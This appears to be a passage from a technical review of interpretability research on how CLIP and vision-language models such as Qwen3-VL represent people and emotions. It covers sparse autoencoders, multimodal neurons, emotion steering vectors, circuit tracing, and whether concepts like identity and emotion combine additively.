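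The features can influence later processing. The researchers attached an autoencoder to the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, and set one feature at a time to a high value. They then gave LLaVA a blank white picture and asked for a one-word description. The average similarity between its answer and the pictures that activated the feature most rose from 0.212 to 0.259. The average was 0.185 for pictures and category names matched at random and 0.283 for those matched correctly.

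That test covered the first 1,000 features without selecting the clearest, which makes it more convincing than a few chosen examples. But ImageNet has no categories for individual people, so an autoencoder trained on it may have few features for them. A researcher looking for a feature for Ana would need to train the autoencoder on pictures that include her and enough other people to distinguish her from them.

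### Whether one feature serves pictures and text

Like OpenAI's person neurons, a sparse feature in the image encoder could respond to both a person's face and their printed name. An autoencoder trained on CLIP's shared space could also learn a feature that is active for both a photograph of Ana and the typed words "a photo of Ana".

Such features seem to be uncommon in ordinary CLIP models. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) cites a 2025 study that trained autoencoders on the shared space and found that most features were active only for images or only for text. This may be because CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in different regions of the space, even when they match. CLIP is trained to place a caption closer to its own picture than to others, but the two can still be far apart. An autoencoder that reconstructs both kinds of vector may therefore learn separate features for them.

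*Sparse CLIP* instead makes the representations sparse while CLIP is training. According to the paper, the resulting features serve both images and text, and the model performs about as well as ordinary versions. If so, the separation in existing models comes from how researchers train CLIP and extract the features, and is not an unavoidable result of matching images with text.

### Whether features add when concepts combine

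A sparse autoencoder rebuilds every vector as a sum of features, but that doesn't guarantee that the features for Ana and happiness will both be active for a photograph of happy Ana. The 2025 study of CLIP measured the features' purity and their influence on LLaVA, neither of which tests how two features behave together.

The autoencoder's penalty on activations can favour a single feature for a combination of concepts over separate features for each concept. Suppose CLIP's embedding is perfectly additive, with Ana at (1, 0), happiness at (0, 1) and happy Ana at (1, 1). An autoencoder with features for Ana and happiness can rebuild happy Ana by giving each an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A feature for happy Ana, pointing along (0.71, 0.71), can rebuild the same vector with an activation of only 1.41. This lowers the penalty, so training favours the combined feature if photographs of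 happy Ana are common enough.

The feature for Ana then activates at 1 when she is alone in the picture and not smiling, and at 0 when she is smiling. It stays at 0 for Ben whether or not he is smiling, so the interaction formula gives −1, even though the embedding has no interaction. Versions that keep only the *K* strongest features also favor combined features, because a combined feature takes up one of the *K* places instead of two.

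This may partly explain why dictionary learning did worse than vectors from labelled pictures when Stein and colleagues used separate concepts to predict combinations. A larger dictionary has more room for combined features, and the purity score wouldn't penalise them. A feature for happy Ana would usually score higher than a feature for Ana, because photographs of happy Ana look more alike than photographs of her in every mood.

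## Emotions and people in models that answer in text, 2023 to 2026

CLIP can only score how well a picture matches a text. Newer models, such as LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, pass features from an image encoder to a language model, which can describe a face in sentences. Researchers can therefore change the activations for a photograph, ask the model how the person feels, and see how the answer changes.

### How a picture enters a language model

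*Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design. An image encoder turns each patch of the picture into a vector. A projection layer converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted vectors, called image tokens, in one sequence with the user's question and writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time.

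Image tokens and word tokens pass through the same layers, so a typed word can activate the same neuron as a picture. In CLIP, a neuron in the image encoder could respond to a word only if it was printed in the picture. A neuron can also be linked to a word by making the model more likely to write it. For example, a neuron that is active for pictures of horses and raises the probability of "horse" connects the pictures with the word, even if the typed word "horse" doesn't activate it.

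### Neurons that turn pictures into words

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, looked for neurons with this output link in a model that joined an image encoder, BEIT, to a language model, GPT-J. BEIT was trained on pictures without text, and GPT-J was trained on text alone. Only the projection between them was trained on captioned pictures.

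The researchers first checked whether the projection turned pictures into words. They found the entries in GPT-J's vocabulary nearest to the projected vectors for 1,000 pictures. These entries matched the pictures no better than the entries nearest to random vectors, scoring 19.17 on a CLIP-based measure compared with 19.22. The model's captions scored 23.62. The translation into words therefore had to happen inside the language model.

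To find the neurons responsible for the caption's first noun, the researchers multiplied each neuron's activation on the image tokens by the gradient of the noun's score. The product estimates how much the neuron contributed to the noun. A neuron's output weights then show which words it promotes. For example, unit 2019 in layer 14 is active on horses and promotes "horses", "racing" and "ponies". About half of the high-scoring neurons promoted mostly recognisable English words. Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the noun's probability by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers hardly changed it.

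Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28. Pan and colleagues, who studied LLaVA and InstructBLIP, found theirs mostly in the higher layers. The two studies used different models and different scores. Pan's score counts only a neuron's direct contribution to predicting a word, which probably favours layers near the output. A gradient also counts the effects that early neurons have through later ones.

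Both methods select neurons by what they help the model write. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and Lu, 2025) instead sorts neurons by the input they respond to, into visual neurons, text neurons and mixed neurons that respond to both. The mixed neurons are more like CLIP's multimodal neurons than those the other two methods select, except that they respond to words typed as text rather than printed in an image.

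### Emotion vectors from stories and faces

Emotions are harder to study this way than horses, because a model can convey sadness without using the word "sad". Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, therefore looked for directions instead of single neurons. They studied anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, which each have about eight billion parameters.

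They collected examples of each emotion from seven sources. Three were sets of stories written by different language models, two were collections of real faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), and two were sets of generated images, one of portraits and one of scenes with an emotional atmosphere. Each story set had 1,200 stories per emotion. Each image source had 3,000 pictures per emotion, except RAF-DB, which had at most 500.

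The method for finding emotion vectors from text came from Anthropic's 2026 work on emotion concepts in language models. A language model writes stories about a character who feels a given emotion, and the researchers record another model's activations as it processes the stories. In the two story sets that Xing and colleagues generated, fewer than 1% of the stories they inspected contained the emotion word, so the vectors represent more than that word.

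For each model and source, they built the six vectors as follows:

1. They recorded activations about two-thirds of the way through the model. For a story, they averaged over the tokens from position 50 onwards. For a picture, they averaged over all its image tokens.
2. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the mean of the six averages.
3. They used neutral stories or pictures to find the main directions in which activations vary without any emotion, and removed those directions.
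4. They scaled each vector to length 1.

Vectors from AffectNet could sort new faces into the six emotions. Qwen3-VL's vectors labeled 51.4% of the faces correctly, compared with 47.6% when the researchers asked the model directly and 16.7% for guessing.

The choice of photographs affected the vectors more than the choice of model did. Of the 50 test pictures closest to the disgust vector that Qwen3-VL produced from RAF-DB, only 8% were labeled "disgust", while 46% were happy and 44% neutral. When the vector came from AffectNet and was tested on AffectNet pictures, 80% of the closest pictures were labeled "disgust".

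### Similar relations in different directions

Xing and colleagues compared the text and image vectors for the same emotion inside each model. The average cosine similarity was between 0.15 and 0.31 in all 36 combinations of three story sets, four image sources and three models. These values are well above the near-zero similarity expected for random directions, but the text and image vectors still differ mostly in direction.

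This may be because stories about sad people and photographs of sad faces share sadness but differ in much of their other content. In Ministral-3, the sadness vector from stories promotes "lonely" and "loneliness", while the one from faces promotes "tears" and "crying".

The emotions can still have similar relations to one another in both sets. For example, fear might be closer to surprise than to happiness in both the text vectors and the image vectors, even if the two sets point in quite different directions. If so, a single rotation could bring one set close to the other, because rotating a set doesn't change the angles between its vectors.

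The researchers tested this by fitting a rotation to five emotions and applying it to the sixth. They repeated the test for each emotion and averaged the results. For Qwen3-VL and the stories by Qwen3-Max, the cosine similarities were:

| Image source | Before rotation | Left-out emotion after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Generated portraits | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| AffectNet | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Generated scenes | 0.24 | 0.29 |
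| RAF-DB | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Leaving one emotion out when fitting the rotation is essential, because a rotation fitted to all six emotions gave similarities of 0.89 to 0.98 but still reached 0.86 when random directions replaced the image vectors. With one emotion left out, random directions scored about zero.

As a stricter control, the researchers shuffled the emotion labels and repeated the fitting. The real labels did clearly better in all 27 comparisons using AffectNet and the generated images, but in only four of the nine using RAF-DB. For RAF-DB, the rotation usually made the left-out emotion less similar than before. The rotation therefore often carries over to a sixth emotion, but this depends on the photographs.

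Five vectors don't fully determine a rotation in 4,096 dimensions, so the researchers chose the rotation that changed the vectors least. Some of the similarity after rotation may have existed before it. That can't explain the result for Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, where vectors for the same emotion and source had a similarity of about zero before rotation, and the left-out emotion reached 0.13 to 0.45 afterward.

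### Why a text vector can change the reading of a face

The researchers then added one emotion vector to the activation of every image token while the models processed photographs of faces. They scaled the vector to half the average length of an activation in that layer, and used only photographs that the model had previously labelled correctly. They asked "How does this person feel?", started the answer with "They feel", and recorded how the probabilities of the emotion words changed.

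The table gives average changes in log-probability for Qwen3-VL on AffectNet. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, an increase of 4.96 multiplies a probability by about 140.

| Added vector | Matching emotion | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL's image vector | +4.96 | −1.43 |
| Qwen3-VL's text vector | +4.77 | −1.09 |
| Random direction | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Ministral-3's image vector, unchanged | +0.04 | +0.18 |
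| Ministral-3's image vector, after rotation | +3.33 | −0.45 |

The researchers used the text vector without rotating it or otherwise adapting it to pictures, and it worked almost as well as the image vector, although the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.25. Text vectors also worked about as well as image vectors in the other two models, where all the effects were smaller.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose the text vector for happiness is (0.5, 0.87, 0) and the image vector is (0.5, 0, 0.87). The first entry stands for happiness itself, the second for what happy stories have in common, and the third for what smiling faces have in common. Cosine similarity counts all three entries equally, so it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But if the later layers use only the first entry to answer the question, both vectors change the answer by the same amount.

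Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers brought the three models' vectors into one common space and averaged them for each emotion over all models and sources. The six averages span a subspace of at most five dimensions. The researchers split each of Qwen3-VL's image vectors into a part inside this subspace and a part outside it. With both parts scaled to length 1, the inside part raised the matching emotion by 5.39, slightly more than the whole vector did, and the outside part raised it by 1.00.

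The researchers fitted the rotation for Ministral-3's vector (last row of the table) using 3,000 ImageNet photographs run through both models and no emotion labels. The two models therefore arrange emotions similarly relative to other visual content, even though their activations use different coordinates.

A large change in probability doesn't always change the answer, because the matching emotion may start out very unlikely. When Qwen3-VL wrote full answers, adding the disgust vector made it name disgust for only 32 of 3,500 photographs. Adding the vectors for the other five emotions made it name the matching emotion 14% to 60% of the time.

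When the researchers removed the space spanned by the six AffectNet emotion vectors from Qwen3-VL's image tokens, the model's accuracy on AffectNet fell from 98.6% to 78.1%. Removing a random space of the same size had almost no effect. The vectors therefore normally help the model recognize emotions, but it can usually recognize them without the vectors.

### Changing the emotion but not the gender

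Xing and colleagues also asked Qwen3-VL about the person's gender, using RAF-DB photographs and the same added emotion vectors. They did this because a vector's effect on the emotion would mean little if adding it disturbed everything the model had extracted from a face. They didn't run this comparison on the other models.

| Added emotion | Emotion answer changed | Gender answer changed |
|---|---|---|
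| Anger | 79% | 2% |
| Sadness | 62% | 0% |
| Fear | 54% | 0% |
| Happiness | 38% | 4% |
| Surprise | 38% | 1% |
| Disgust | 13% | 3% |
| Average | 47% | 2% |

The push lowered accuracy on emotion from 98.2% to 52.7%, but accuracy on gender only from 96.1% to 95.0%. Emotion and gender are therefore largely separable in this model, as one would expect if their directions were nearly perpendicular.

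The comparison probably overstates the separation somewhat, because it counts only changed answers. If the model gave one gender a very high probability, that probability could have fallen a lot without changing the answer. The experiment also didn't test whether adding a gender vector changes the emotion answers. It might, because people often read the same expression differently on men and women, and a model could learn this from captions.

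Separable concepts may still interact. Suppose the happiness vector raised the log-probability of "happy" by 6 for women and by 4 for men. The interaction would be 2, even if all the gender answers stayed the same. RAF-DB's photographs have gender labels, so splitting the existing results by gender would test for such an interaction.

Related judgements changed more than judgements of gender did. Adding a vector for anger or fear made Qwen3-VL more likely to choose "dangerous" over "safe", and adding one for happiness made it less likely to. The model may be reasonably inferring danger from an angry face, or the vectors may carry some of the meaning of danger.

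When the researchers asked about the assistant, or about someone who wasn't in the photograph, instead of the person in it, the added vector still had roughly 70% of its effect on the matching emotion. The vector therefore seems to add happiness to the whole conversation more than it attaches happiness to one person. This is another form of the binding problem, and it would matter in a photograph of happy Ana beside sad Ben. The researchers added the same vector to all the image tokens, so a fairer test of binding would add happiness only to the tokens that cover Ben's face, then ask about each person.

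### Following an emotion through the layers

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, traced how information about an emotion passes from the picture to the answer. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. The researchers worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B, a smaller relative of the model above, and four emotions: happiness, sadness, anger and fear.

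They started with emotional pictures of people, animals, cartoon characters and emojis, and had an image generator make a neutral version of each. The model received one of the two versions with a neutral sentence, such as "I found a piece of paper in my pocket", and had to continue the text with emotion. The continuation turned to relief and gratitude with a happy picture, and to loneliness with a sad one.

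The researchers then ran the model on the neutral picture but replaced some of its activations with those from the emotional picture, a method called activation patching. Patching restored the emotion most at the image tokens in layers 0 to 7, at the tokens of the written prompt in layers 8 to 18, and at the last token before the answer from layer 19 on. The largest gains in each stage were 15 to 17%.

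Part of this order follows from the model's design. The model writes its answer from the last token, so anything in the picture that affects the answer has to reach that token. The less obvious result is that the prompt's tokens already carry the emotion in the middle layers, even though they contain no part of the picture.

Few of the important attention heads before layer 19 served all four emotions, though sadness, anger and fear shared some. Most of the important heads in later layers served all four. Switching off the heads for anger weakened the angry tone of the continuations, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect.

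Zhang and colleagues also strengthened the circuit by doubling the selected heads' attention to the picture and multiplying the activations of selected neurons by 1.5. Qwen3-VL-4B's average score on nine emotion benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 64.8%, and the 8B version's from 62.0% to 64.3%.

On the benchmark MER2023, strengthening only the selected heads raised the score from 53.9% to 59.1%, but strengthening the same number of random heads raised it to 56.4%. Nearly half of the gain may therefore come from increased attention to the picture in general, which makes the result weaker evidence for the circuit than it seems.

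### Neurons for emotions in faces and voices

In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three models that accept both speech and pictures to test whether the same neurons help recognise an emotion in a face and in a voice. Unlike the studies of vectors, this one changed individual neurons in the language model's MLPs.

For each neuron, the researchers measured how often its activation was positive for anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral examples. They scored the neuron by the gap between its highest and second-highest frequencies, and kept the top 0.5% of neurons for each category. They did this once with faces and once with speech. The face and speech sets for the same emotion overlapped only slightly, but more than sets for different emotions did.

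They then switched off each set and measured accuracy on faces showing the matching emotion. The table gives the averages over the five categories.

| Model | No change | Neurons found with faces off | Neurons found with speech off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 60.5% | 34.7% | 42.4% | 60.2% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 64.0% | 53.7% | 58.7% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 48.6% | 38.2% | 41.4% | 47.5% |

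Neurons found with speech alone caused 50% to 70% as much damage as neurons found with faces. Accuracy on the other emotions hardly changed. The transfer also worked in the other direction, although the models were poor at recognising emotion in speech to begin with, with an accuracy of 27% to 37% compared with 20% for guessing.

Multiplying the neurons' activations by 1.5 had the opposite effect. For neurons found with faces, Gemma's accuracy on the matching emotion rose from 60.5% to 76.9%, while its accuracy on the other emotions fell from 60.5% to 55.9%. The model may have recognised anger better, for example, or only answered "anger" more readily. Many of the neurons were in middle and later layers, where, as the researchers acknowledge, activations may partly represent the choice of answer. The researchers shuffled the lettered answer options, so the neurons can't simply represent a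 particular letter, but they could still represent the category "anger" instead of the signs of anger in a face or voice.

These sets are also much larger than the single happiness neuron in CLIP. The study doesn't show whether any one neuron in them would have a noticeable effect by itself.

### A person and an emotion together

The three emotion studies did not look for neurons or vectors that represent particular people. Their methods average over many faces, which removes whatever is specific to one person. This averaging is why an emotion vector can work on a photograph of a stranger, but it also hides any interaction between the person and the emotion.

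Zhang and colleagues' picture pairs could reveal such interactions. Each pair shows the same subject with and without an emotion, so subtracting one picture's activations from the other's cancels the part that comes from the person. If happiness added the same vector for everyone, all the happy pairs would give the same difference, apart from noise. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences to get one direction per emotion. Measuring how much the differences vary from person to person would show how well the additive model holds.

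This would work only if the image generator preserved each person's identity. Four face-recognition networks gave the two versions of a face average similarities of 0.34 to 0.53, compared with 0.04 to 0.20 for random pairs. By this measure, the versions were clearly related but not identical. Some of the difference may come from the expression itself, since such networks retain information about expression.

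Zhang and colleagues also measured how strengthening the emotion circuit affected celebrity recognition, as part of a general test of perception. Out of a possible 200 points, the score went from 163.8 to 160.9 in Qwen3-VL-4B, from 180.6 to 182.4 in the 8B version and from 140.3 to 133.2 in LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-OneVision's scores for reading text and judging positions fell by similar amounts, so its drop was not specific to people. Strengthening the circuit left the recognition of people mostly intact, much as adding emotion vectors left gender intact. But the test didn't vary the celebrities' expressions, so it can't show whether a model represents a happy celebrity as the sum of the person and the happiness.
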